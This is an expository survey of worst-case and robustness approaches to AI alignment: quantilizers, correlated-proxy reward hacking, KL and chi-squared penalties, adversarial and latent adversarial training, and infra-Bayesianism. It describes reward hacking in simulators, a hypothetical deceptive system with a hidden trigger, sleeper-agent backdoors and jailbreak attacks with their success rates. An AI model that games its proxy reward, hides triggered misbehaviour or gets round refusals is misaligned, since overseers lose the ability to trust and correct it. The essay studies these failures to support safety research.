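The proof is about the length of programs, while Vassilev's conclusion is about blocking harmful prompts. Suppose a policy forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, and there are statements about the programs that output them that no checker can verify. A few lines of code can still block them all, because the code doesn't need to verify those statements. The policy is crude, since it stops historians and misses synonyms. The hard part is writing a policy that captures what people mean by harm. Vassilev's examples of ambiguous requests, such as asking how people break the encryption that banks use, illustrate this well, but the theorem does not depend on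 them.

Vassilev extends the result to real systems, which accept prompts only up to a fixed length. The proof is supposed to produce a true statement that the checker cannot verify, but in one branch the statement it relies on is false. A length limit also makes the number of prompts finite, so a table of the forbidden ones would be a perfect filter. Nobody could build such a table, just as Vassilev says nobody could test every possible prompt, but that makes the problem impractical rather than unsolvable. His practical advice, to keep searching for new adversarial prompts and update the policy, does not depend on the proof.

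*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no single program can inspect every other program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has a given property. The paper concludes that it is impossible to decide whether a general enough AI system has any non-trivial alignment property. This rules out an inspector that works for all systems, but designers could still try to prove that a particular system is safe and refuse to run any system without such a proof. They would sometimes reject a safe system, because some true safety statements have no proof, as the paper also argues from Gödel's theorem.

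*The Alignment Trap* (2025) makes the broadest of these claims. It argues that safety in the traditional engineering sense needs an enumeration that is impossible in the domains where people use AI, so no system can be both AI and "safety-critical". But people often prove things about cases they cannot enumerate. A programmer can prove that a sorting routine works for every list without checking each one. Cryptographic guarantees are closer to what alignment needs, because they cover attackers whose methods nobody has listed.

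### Adversaries with limited computing power

Shlegeris uses cryptography as an example of a useful worst-case assumption. The inventors of public-key cryptography assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message. That is usually false, but a method that works under this assumption also works in easier situations.

A typical test for encryption is a game in which the attacker submits two messages of equal length, receives an encrypted copy of one chosen at random, and guesses which it was. The encryption is secure if no attacker with a polynomial running time can guess correctly noticeably more than 50% of the time. Polynomial means, roughly, that doubling the length of the secret key multiplies the attacker's work by no more than some fixed factor. Trying every key is not polynomial, because the work doubles with each extra bit. An attacker testing a trillion keys a second would need about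 10¹⁹ years to try every 128-bit key.

The cryptographic definition of security covers every efficient attack, including those nobody has invented. It therefore has an uncertainty set, which the cryptographer specifies by limiting the attacker's resources rather than listing strategies. The guarantee still depends on assumptions. Nobody has proved that the mathematical problems behind public-key encryption are hard, and the security game does not cover an attacker who bribes an employee for the key.

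Some encryption stays secure even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. If the sender combines each bit of a message with a fresh random bit known only to the sender and receiver, the encrypted message looks like random digits whatever the original said. The attacker is an unbounded optimizer, but it can use only the encrypted text, which reveals nothing about the message except its length.

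*Logical Induction* (2016) limits running time for a different purpose. It studies how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The paper treats each probability as the market price of a share that pays 1 if the statement turns out to be true. It requires that no trader whose strategy can be computed in polynomial time can exploit the market. A trader exploits the market if it has a chance of unlimited profit while its possible losses stay limited.

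One trader in the paper buys a share whenever a statement's price falls below one level, say 0.45, and sells when it rises above a higher one, say 0.55. It gains at least 0.10 each time the price rises from the lower level to the higher, and it limits its risk by capping how many shares it holds. If the price kept swinging forever, this trader would exploit the market, so in a market that meets the requirement the price must eventually settle. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) generalizes the argument to show that the prices must come to reflect every pattern a polynomial-time method can find, because otherwise a trader could use the method to exploit the market.

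The requirement lists no trading strategies. It also guarantees only long-run behavior, so a trader can make a large profit before the prices improve. That may be acceptable for beliefs about mathematics, but it would be poor protection against an adversary that needs to succeed only once.

### Which parts alignment has

The cryptographic game and the market each have a complete threat model and a reason why limited computing power protects the defender.

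| | Encryption | Logical induction | Misaligned optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted moves | Submit messages, see one encrypted, guess | Buy and sell shares at the market's prices | Whatever the system can do in the world |
| Limit on resources | Polynomial running time | Polynomial running time | The system's actual computing power |
| Success | Guessing noticeably better than chance | Unlimited profit at limited risk | Harm, with no agreed definition |
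| Why the limit helps | Breaking the code probably needs far more computation | Prices adjust to every efficient trader | No known reason |

An AI system has limited computing power, and its developer may know how much. That limit alone does not rule out the harm people fear, because there is no evidence that causing it requires more computation than the system has. Cryptographers chose problems that appear to be hard, but the problems a misaligned system would have to solve, such as finding a software flaw or persuading an engineer, were not chosen for their difficulty, and people can solve both.

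Researchers have defined success for narrow harms, like the injuries in Redwood's stories, but not for harm in general. Similarly, the permitted moves are easy to write down for a chess program but not for a system with internet access. So the complaint about misaligned optimizers is mostly that nobody has stated the problem. An infinite worst case is a lesser worry, because even catastrophic harm to the people now alive has an upper limit.

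Stating the problem precisely would not make it easy to solve. If the permitted moves included everything a superintelligent system could do, every design might reach that upper limit, and designers could not use the worst case to choose between them. Restricting the moves looks more promising. The encryption with fresh random bits shows that a designer who controls what an adversary can see and do may not need any limit on how well it thinks. But the designer would also have to leave the system enough freedom to be useful.

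## Can a set be drawn around the unknown true objective?

Designers of an AI system can rarely write down everything they want from it, so they cannot list every objective that might be the true one. They usually know more about familiar behaviour. If people have traded shares for years and seldom caused a crash, a system that trades the way people do should seldom cause one either, whatever else its designers care about. Several researchers have used this observation to build uncertainty sets. They start from a reference distribution, the behaviour of people or of a trusted policy, and assume that the proxy reward is not too wrong on average over that behaviour.

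### Sampling from the best of ordinary behaviour

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer in 2015 as a safer alternative to a system that maximizes its proxy reward. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, illustrates the danger of maximizing with the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer ranks actions by proxy reward and keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of a reference distribution over actions. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their reference probabilities. Suppose the reference distribution comes from human traders who choose among 1,000 plans with equal probability, and only the most profitable plan would crash the market. The traders cause a crash 0.1% of the time, and a maximizer causes one every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01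 picks one of the ten most profitable plans, so it causes a crash 10% of the time.

The increase has a limit that does not depend on which plans are harmful. Write g(a) for the probability of action a under the reference distribution. The quantilizer never gives an action a probability above g(a)/q. If c(a) is the cost of the action, and no cost is negative, then

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ sum over a of c(a)·g(a)/q = (expected cost of the reference distribution)/q.

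With q = 0.01 and a reference cost of 0.001, the bound is 0.1. The trading example reaches it exactly if a crash costs 1 and everything else costs 0. Without the rule against negative costs, a large benefit from one plan could cancel a large harm from another in the average, and the quantilizer might pick only the harmful plan.

The uncertainty set contains every non-negative cost function whose average over the reference distribution is at most 0.001. For any policy, the worst function in the set puts all the cost on the action whose probability the policy has raised by the largest factor, so the worst-case expected cost is 0.001 times that factor. The designers can compute this without knowing what the harm would look like. Among all policies with the same limit on the factor, the quantilizer gets the most proxy reward, because it raises the probabilities of actions to the limit, starting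 with the highest-reward action, and stops when the probabilities add up to 1.

The guarantee weakens quickly when a system makes many decisions. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps in a row, and a person takes each one 1% of the time, causing the disaster once in a million attempts. If each step has the highest proxy reward available at that point, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes all three every time. Each step becomes 100 times more likely, so the disaster becomes a million times more likely.

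A reader of *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* (Demski, 2017), an essay by another MIRI researcher, doubted that anyone could make 100 decisions this way unless the reference behaviour was already very close to the desired behaviour. The arithmetic supports this doubt, because keeping the total factor at 100 over 100 decisions means setting q to about 0.955 for each one, so the system would discard only the worst 4.5% of what a person might do. The designers could instead rank whole sequences of 100 decisions and apply the factor once. But if a person makes each decision well 90% of the time, the chance that all 100 go well is about 1 in 38,000, and a factor of 100 raises that to less than 0.3%.

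Demski adds that there is no clear guidance on how low to set q. If designers keep lowering it and the results keep improving, they have no obvious reason to stop. A quantilizer might also solve its problem by building a maximizer. At present few people solve problems by building superintelligent systems, so this has very little probability under the reference distribution. If highly intelligent quantilizers were common, the tools for building a maximizer would be readily available. Taylor's bound would still hold, but the reference cost might no longer be small.

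### An adversary with a budget

Demski explains quantilizers by imagining an adversary with limited power to deceive the designers about their true utility function, which scores outcomes by how much they want them. The adversary can use all its power to make one very bad option look very good, or spread it thinly over many options. In the trading example, suppose it can overstate the value of the 1,000 plans by 0.001 on average. It can overstate one plan by 1, ten plans by 0.1 each, or every plan by 0.001. Against a maximizer, it puts the whole error on the chosen plan, and the designers lose 1. Against the quantilizer, they lose 0.1 on average, whether the adversary targets one or all of the ten plans the quantilizer picks from.

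The usual alternative is to put a probability distribution over the possible utility functions and maximize the expected value. Demski thinks this only moves the problem, because the designers have to specify the distribution correctly, and a system that optimizes hard against a slightly wrong distribution seems about as likely to fail. The adversarial version gives a guarantee for every error within the budget.

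One reader replied that specifying the right class of adversaries is probably not much easier than specifying a class of utility functions. This seems about half right. The designers no longer have to say which errors are likely, because the set includes errors that nobody has thought of. But they still have to state the budget, which is hard when the harm is rare. If traders cause a crash 1% of the time instead of 0.1%, the bound for the quantilizer rises from 0.1 to 1, which rules out nothing. About 3,000 trades without a crash would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, but showing that a rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion.

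### Proxies that correlate with the truth

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) replaces the budget with a correlation, which designers can sometimes estimate. One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all vehicles. When people drive normally, higher speeds and shorter commutes go together. A system that optimized average speed used its cars to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway moving quickly while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

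Some earlier work in robust optimization put a box around the true reward by assuming that the proxy is never wrong by more than a constant. Laidlaw and colleagues reject this assumption because the error can be arbitrarily large in cases like the blocked ramp. Requiring an unhackable proxy, as Skalse and colleagues defined it, is too strict to be useful. Laidlaw and colleagues instead limit the error only over the behaviour of a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. They call a proxy r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

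They tested the definition in five environments. Besides the traffic simulator, they used a pandemic simulator, where the policy sets lockdown rules and the proxy leaves out some political costs, and a diabetes simulator, where the proxy favours spending less on insulin. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The fifth was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model on the scores of a reward model fitted to people's judgments. A small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, and optimizing the proxy without restraint brought the true reward below the reference policy's.

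Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

(gain in true reward)/σ ≥ (1/r) × ( (gain in proxy reward)/σₚ − √((1 − r²)·χ²) ).

The gains are relative to the reference policy, and σ and σₚ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's behaviour is from the reference policy's. It is based on the ratio of how often the new policy produces each combination of situation and action to how often the reference policy does. χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1.

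Comparing the situations that policies reach, as well as their actions, partly solves the problem quantilizers have with repeated decisions. In the diabetes simulator, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, so its choices look almost the same while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the penalties based only on choices can guarantee an improvement. Their method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), instead subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward, so it penalizes the drift itself.

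In the traffic simulator, the reference policy earned a true reward of −2,280, a policy optimized for the proxy alone earned −57,380, and ORPO earned −1,150. Training on the true reward gave −930. ORPO's result is good, but it uses the penalty strength that worked best. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) points out that this strength was chosen using the true reward, which the designers of a real system would not know.

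### The worst reward in the set

Liu and colleagues make the robust problem explicit by training a policy against the worst true reward compatible with the correlation. Their uncertainty set contains every reward function that has a given mean, a given variance and a correlation of r with the proxy, measured under the reference policy. Because the variance is fixed, the adversary cannot make every situation terrible at once, much as the ellipsoid allows a few large errors only if the others are small. The choice of mean and variance does not affect which policy is best, so they set the mean to 0 and the variance to 1 and rescale the proxy in the same way.

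Let p be the new policy's expected proxy reward after this rescaling. Their Theorem 1 states that if the true reward is in the set, and the new policy does nothing that the reference policy never does, then

gain in true reward ≥ r·p − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − p²).

Every reward in the set equals r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a function W with mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with the proxy under the reference policy. The proxy part contributes r·p, and the adversary controls only W. Because W is uncorrelated with the proxy, the adversary can't use it to penalize departures from the reference policy that simply follow the proxy. Those account for p² of the total departure χ², which leaves χ² − p² for the adversary to penalize.

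For example, let r be 0.6, and suppose half of the reference policy's behaviour has a proxy reward of +1 and the other half −1. A new policy that stays within the high-scoring half has p = 1. Its guaranteed true reward depends on how narrowly it concentrates within that half.

| Share of the high-scoring behaviour that the new policy uses | χ² | Guaranteed gain (Theorem 1) | Guaranteed gain (ORPO's bound) |
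|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1 | +0.6 | +0.33 |
| 8/9 | 1.25 | +0.2 | +0.18 |
| 2/3 | 2 | −0.2 | −0.22 |
| 1/100 | 199 | −10.7 | −17.1 |

In the third row, the worst reward function gives −0.2 to everything the new policy does, 2.2 to the high-scoring behaviour that the policy neglects, and −0.6 to the low-scoring half. With these values, its correlation with the proxy is still 0.6, and nothing in the reference data could rule it out.

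Theorem 1 gives the higher guarantee in every row because it is the exact minimum over the set. Both bounds become negative at the same divergence, about 1.56 in this example, so they always give the same answer about whether a policy is sure to do at least as well as the reference policy. They differ only in how much better or worse it might do.

### Results in five environments

Liu and colleagues compared their max-min method with ORPO in the same five environments. The table gives the true reward in each environment's own units and the worst case in standard deviations of the true reward under the reference policy, which scores 0 on that scale.

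| Environment | True reward: reference policy | True reward: ORPO | True reward: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Diabetes | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| RLHF | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

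The max-min method had a better worst case than ORPO in all five environments, by a factor of more than 70 in two of them. It earned less true reward than ORPO in three, as robust methods usually do. Part of its advantage came from careful estimation. When Liu and colleagues trained ORPO's estimate of the divergence more thoroughly, ORPO's worst case in the tomato world improved to −1.09, better than the max-min result.

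Every worst case in the table is negative, whereas keeping the reference policy would have given a worst case of 0. None of these trained policies therefore had a guaranteed improvement, although most of them did improve. A perfect solution to the max-min problem could not have a worst case below 0, because the reference policy is always one of the options. The shortfall probably comes from the difficulty of training a neural network to solve the problem rather than from an error in the theorem.

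The results also depend heavily on r, which designers usually do not know. Liu and colleagues tried nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9, in every environment except RLHF. In 23 of the 36 combinations, their policy earned less true reward than the reference policy, which they define as reward hacking. In the traffic simulator only 0.3 and 0.4 gave an improvement, while in the pandemic and diabetes simulators only 0.7 and above did.

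For the main comparison, they chose the r that produced the best computed worst case. This is a questionable way to size an uncertainty set, because r is supposed to describe how the proxy relates to the truth. It would be the same mistake to set the limit on the shortage in the two-option example by checking which limit gave the best guarantee. They accept that neither method comes with a principled way to choose r, and they suggest two ways to do it. One is to minimize the largest regret over all values of r. The other is to have people judge the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's behaviour and compute a confidence interval. With 100 independent judgments and a sample correlation of 0.6, the standard 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71. At the lower end, the guaranteed gain of 0.2 in the second row of the earlier table shrinks to about 0.01.

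The set may also contain reward functions that no reasonable person would hold. In a variant of the method, Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, with unknown weights. The worst cases over this smaller set were positive, at +0.20 in the traffic simulator and +0.65 in the pandemic simulator. When they recomputed the worst cases using the features of the true reward, which included commute time and political cost, the results fell to −0.12 and −0.17, respectively. The guarantee failed because the original list of features was incomplete.

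### Where the reference policy never goes

Theorem 1 assumes that the new policy does nothing the reference policy never does, and Liu and colleagues explain why they cannot drop this condition. The mean, variance and correlation are all averages over the reference policy's behaviour, so they do not constrain the reward for behaviour it never produces. The adversary can make that reward arbitrarily low. A KL ball around observed frequencies treats an outcome that nobody has observed as impossible, whereas here an action that nobody has observed could be arbitrarily bad.

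In theory this makes the method very cautious. The divergence is infinite for any policy that does something the reference policy never does, so the optimal policy avoids all such behaviour. In practice a neural network estimates the divergence by learning to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and it can miss differences. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's policy spent about 0.04% of its time in the traffic simulator on behaviour that the reference policy never produced, while their own policy spent none. In the pandemic and diabetes simulators the network detected no such behaviour for any policy, but they suspect that it may have failed to detect it.

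The worst cases in the table above exclude this behaviour. In the tomato world, where situations are easy to count, ORPO's policy spent 0.025% of its time on unseen behaviour and the max-min policy 0.001%. If the worst imaginable reward were −1,000,000, these shares would lower ORPO's worst case from −1.51 to about −252 and the max-min policy's from −1.37 to about −11. With no lower limit on the reward, both would be minus infinity. The limit has to come from something other than the correlation, and the method does not supply one.

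### Errors with heavy tails

Developers who use RLHF usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward to limit how far the trained model's responses can move from those of the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether this works depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. When the error is light-tailed, meaning that large errors are extremely rare, the best policies reach arbitrarily high true utility as the penalty weakens. When it is heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while their true utility is no higher than the original model's. The paper calls this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it.

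For example, suppose the probability that the error exceeds t is 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. An error above a million then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ under the original model. If a new policy gives responses with errors that large 0.1% of the time and leaves the rest unchanged, its average proxy reward rises by at least 1,000, yet its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.03. The 0.1% may be worthless. If the errors instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same change would have a KL divergence of about 500 million, which no developer's penalty would allow.

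The chi-squared divergence is much larger, about 10¹² in the heavy-tailed case, and its square root, which ORPO penalizes, is about a million. More generally, the gain in proxy reward is at most √χ² standard deviations, so a policy with a tiny divergence cannot gain an enormous proxy reward as long as the standard deviation is finite.

Kwa and colleagues also measured actual reward models and found their tails consistent with light-tailed error, which is reassuring about those models. This may help explain why the chi-squared penalty was only slightly better than the KL penalty in the RLHF experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, with a true reward of 16.94 against 16.81. But heavy-tailed distributions are common in real-world data, and Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors.

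### Which set a penalty implies

The KL penalty looks like a rule of thumb with no uncertainty set behind it, but it has one. Let e be the amount by which the proxy overstates the true reward. The inequality behind the dual formula for KL balls implies that, for any λ above zero,

average e under the new policy ≤ λ·KL + λ·log E₀[exp(e/λ)],

where E₀ is the average under the original model. A developer who maximizes the proxy reward minus λ times the KL divergence is therefore maximizing a guaranteed level of true reward. The guarantee covers every error function for which E₀[exp(e/λ)] stays below some fixed number. For a heavy-tailed error like the one above, this average is infinite whatever the value of λ, so no set of this kind contains it. The failure that Kwa and colleagues describe is a case of the truth lying outside the uncertainty set, and developers who never wrote the set down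 would have had little reason to check.

Liu and colleagues cite proofs that several other common penalties, including a bonus for acting more randomly, also turn the training problem into a robust one with an uncertain reward. The penalty equals the most damage an adversary could do by choosing the reward from the corresponding set. So almost any reasonable penalty protects against some uncertainty in the reward, and proving that it solves a robust problem is weak evidence that it solves the right one.

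| Restriction on the policy | Errors in the proxy that it protects against | What the designers must know |
|---|---|---|
| No action more than 1/q times as likely as in the reference distribution (quantilizer) | Overstatements with a limited average over the reference distribution | The limit on that average |
| KL penalty | Light-tailed overstatements | How thin the tails are |
| Chi-squared penalty | Errors that leave a correlation of r with the true reward | The correlation r |

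These sets are usable because every number in the last column describes the proxy's errors over the reference behaviour. Someone can estimate each number, with a stated margin of error, by watching what people or a trusted policy do and judging a sample of it, as a modeller does with past demand. This clearly improves on taking the worst case over every objective the designers might have, under which no proxy reward is worth optimizing.

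In return, the designers have to trust the reference behaviour. The guarantees hold only relative to that behaviour, so a system that does no worse than a careless reference policy may still be careless. Estimating the number also requires people who can recognize good and bad results, which is plausible for traffic but much less so for long pieces of technical work.

Trust in the reference distribution matters most when designers want a system to do something new. For tasks that people already do fairly well, a policy that favours the better part of their behaviour could be useful and reasonably safe. But the guaranteed gain shrinks as the policy moves away from the reference, and there is no guarantee for actions the reference never takes. If the reference distribution were the habits of 11th-century builders, an air conditioner would have probability zero, and these methods would rule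 it out along with everything dangerous that the builders had never tried.

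## Can a set be drawn around the situations an AI meets and the actions it may take?

Quantilizers and reward sets limit how far a system can move from familiar behaviour, but they guarantee nothing in situations the reference policy never meets. Other researchers have tried to bound the situations or the actions themselves.

| Strategy | What it bounds | What follows if the assumptions hold | Main assumption |
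|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed adversarial training | Descriptions of situations | Unacceptable behaviour is unlikely in use | An overseer can judge behaviour in situations nobody can construct |
| Latent adversarial training | Changes to a network's internal activations | Better test results, with no calculated guarantee | Unforeseen inputs affect the network much as the training disturbances do |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Probability distributions over events | Average results approach the best guaranteed level | The world fits at least one of the sets considered |
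| World model and safety specification | Disturbances and failures | A proof that the system avoids failure in the model | The model covers what really happens |
| Limited discretion | The decisions an AI makes and the data it sees | An exact worst-case payoff | The AI can act only through those decisions |

### Describing a situation without building it

Redwood's contractors had to write every piece of text that fooled the classifier, but there are dangerous inputs that nobody can write in advance. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) gives an example from Christiano, a system that behaves badly only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. Somebody may publish them one day, so the system could well meet them in use, but an adversary would have to factor the number to test for this behavior during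 training. A system trying to hide its intentions from its trainers might choose such a signal.

Christiano proposed relaxing the adversary's task so that it only has to describe an input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. An overseer judges how the system would behave on an input that fits the description, and training penalizes the system if the predicted behavior is bad.

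The overseer looks only for unacceptable behaviour, which is narrower than poor performance. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is doing nothing useful. Christiano wanted a standard that would not make a hard task much harder, and that would satisfy people if the system always met it and also performed well on average. This is similar to the earlier demand that a robot never deliberately kill its owner.

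The set of permitted descriptions also needs a limit. If the adversary could describe "inputs that would make the system want to kill everyone", even a safe system would fail on that description. Christiano wanted to exclude such descriptions while allowing ones like the RSA example. Hubinger thought the two kinds might be hard to separate and proposed weighting each description by how likely it is to fit a real situation. If the factors of RSA-2048 have a 5% chance of appearing, and the system always misbehaves when they do, the penalty is 5%. The description of inputs that make the system want to kill everyone would have almost no weight for a safe system.

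Training uses the description with the largest penalty. No penalty can exceed the system's total probability of misbehaving, because each one counts only the misbehaviour that occurs when its description fits. The description "any input at all" would give that total, but an overseer could hardly estimate the total directly, so more specific descriptions are useful for showing where to look.

The weights turn the limit on descriptions into a forecast of what the system will meet in use, and the overseer has to get that forecast right. The overseer also has to predict the system's behaviour on inputs it cannot construct, so it needs inspection tools that still work when the system tries to deceive it. Hubinger's overseer is a strengthened version of the system, with people involved at least at the start, which could be a problem if the system is already misaligned. One answer is to use an older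 version that the developers trust. If that version finds unacceptable behaviour, the developers can search the training history for where it began and retrain from just before that point.

Hubinger also considers how much ordinary testing can show. Suppose a system has behaved acceptably in n training steps, nothing else is known about its failure rate, and use resembles training exactly. If all failure rates were equally likely beforehand, the probability of at least one failure in the next m steps is m/(n + m + 1). After a million good steps, that is about 1% for the next 10,000 steps and 50% for the next million. The calculation does not hold for a system that looks for differences between training and use, such as the date, because it assumes there are none.

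*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explores ways to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour without finding any input that causes it. ARC hopes to build an estimator that an AI system cannot fool, then train the system until the estimate is acceptably small. The plan needs a mathematically defined function that scores the system's outputs, so it still depends on a failure predicate.

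### Disturbing the network from inside

A language model converts text into lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer. Latent adversarial training applies the method of Mądry and colleagues with the set drawn around these activations instead of pixels. It searches for a disturbance of limited size that makes the model misbehave. Activations vary continuously, unlike words, so the search can follow the gradient as it does with pixels. Researchers hope that many different inputs, including ones nobody has imagined, disturb the activations in similar ways.

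The title of *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) states this hope directly. Its method disturbs the model in any direction that leads away from good behaviour. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead pushed the model towards a particular harmful answer. They disturbed four evenly spaced layers and limited the sum of the squared changes in each. They chose the limit by trying several values, so the set's size is based on what worked in training rather than on an estimate of how far real attacks move the activations.

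They tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The table shows how often each kind of attack succeeded.

| Attack | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Another model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker supplies the first words of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
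| Optimized string of characters | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

The last column combines latent training with a similar method that disturbs the model's first layer, so the experiment does not separate their effects on this model. The model scored 61.3% on a general knowledge test, down from 63.9% with refusal training alone. The researchers could still jailbreak it by hand, for instance by presenting a dangerous request as a question about 20th-century history.

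Sheshadri and colleagues' backdoor experiment comes closer to the RSA example. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model behave harmfully, and they tried to remove backdoors without knowing the triggers. A separate model scored the responses to inputs containing the trigger, with higher scores for safer ones. In one case the score rose from −6.95 to −1.27 with ordinary training and to 2.78 with latent training, against about 3.9 without the trigger. In another it rose only from −4.59 to 0.00. They suggest that the method solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave on a hidden signal. That seems too strong, because they already knew roughly what the harmful behaviour looked like, and nothing in their models was trying to hide it. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

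Later results show that the disturbances were too narrow. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of the method on three models. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the older targeted method reduced the harmfulness score from 49.9 to 6.9 for an optimized-string attack, but only from 23.3 to 19.9 for an attack that disguises the request as a coding task. The older methods use one disturbance per training step, which tends to produce one kind of harmful answer.

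Chen and colleagues instead trained hundreds of disturbances together to have large and different effects deeper in the network. The score for the coding attack then fell to 6.3. In a separate experiment, the 64 most dissimilar disturbances protected the model as well as all 512, so variety seems to matter more than number. However, the model refused 12.5% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, up from 5.6% before training. The older method raised that rate to 21.5%.

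The coding attack may have fallen outside the older method's set, or the search may have missed something inside it, and the test scores don't show which. Chen and colleagues accept that all such methods, including theirs, explore only a finite region close to the model's normal activations. The choice of layers also matters. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) found that its defence should avoid very late layers, but it used models that classify text and left open-ended answers for later work.

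### Planning for the worst of several possible worlds

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to deal with an agent whose hypotheses are all too simple. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to complete descriptions of its environment, and the usual guarantees require one of the descriptions to be true. An agent that is itself a small part of the world cannot hold a complete description of it. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be incomplete. It is a convex set K of probability distributions, where convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member. The agent chooses its policy π by the rule

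max over π of ( min over P in K of E[U] ),

where U is the agent's utility and E is the average when events follow P and the agent follows π. For a single decision this is distributionally robust optimization. The theory adds a way to revise the sets after an observation without abandoning a plan that was best beforehand.

Suppose an agent chooses every day between the two options from the start, where A yields 10 − 8u, B yields 4 − u, and the shortage u never exceeds 2. It considers two hypotheses. Under the "mild" one, the expected shortage is at most 0.5 each day, whatever has happened before. Under the "severe" one, it is at most 1. Neither specifies how shortages arise, so an opponent could choose their pattern within these limits. By the earlier calculations, if the mild hypothesis is true, the best guarantee is 6 a day, from choosing A. If only the severe one is true, the best guarantee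 is 3 a day, from choosing B.

The agent could choose A until the total shortage exceeds 0.5 per day played by a margin of 3√T, where T is the number of days it will play, and choose B from then on. Its regret is how far its total payoff falls short of what it could have guaranteed by knowing the right hypothesis, which is 6 or 3 a day. With about 99% probability, the regret stays below roughly 27√T, or 0.27 a day over 10,000 days and 0.027 a day over a million. The agent learns which guarantee it can count on without learning how shortages arise.

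If neither hypothesis is true, the guarantee no longer holds. When the shortage averages 1.5, the agent ends up choosing B and earns 2.5 a day instead of the guaranteed 3. The loss is small only because B's payoff falls slowly. The designers could add a catch-all hypothesis that allows any shortage up to 2. It would certainly be true, but it would guarantee only 2 a day, and if shortages had no limit, the catch-all would guarantee nothing. Infra-Bayesianism therefore doesn't require a complete true description, but someone still has to supply a partial one that is true and narrow enough to be useful.

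Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves regret bounds for problems of this kind, in which each choice has an unknown convex set of distributions and an opponent selects from it. Appel and Kosoy extended the theory in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). Their upper and lower bounds do not match, but they are close enough to determine whether regret over T rounds grows as a power of T with an exponent below 1, so that average regret per round approaches zero. Appel and Kosoy did not address whether the algorithm can run efficiently.

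Like the online regret bounds discussed earlier, these suit low-stakes decisions, because an agent that must try option A to learn whether it is safe needs to survive the trial.

### A model of the world and a definition of failure

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers write down the missing parts before they rely on a system. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and can include uncertainty. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or at least proves a limit on the probability that it does not. In the terms used here, the world model contains the uncertainty set and the specification is the failure predicate.

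Control engineers already work this way. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) starts with a system's state, the engineer's control input, a bounded set of disturbances and a failure set of states the system must never enter. The maximal robust safe set contains every state from which some control policy can avoid failure forever, whatever disturbances from the bounded set occur.

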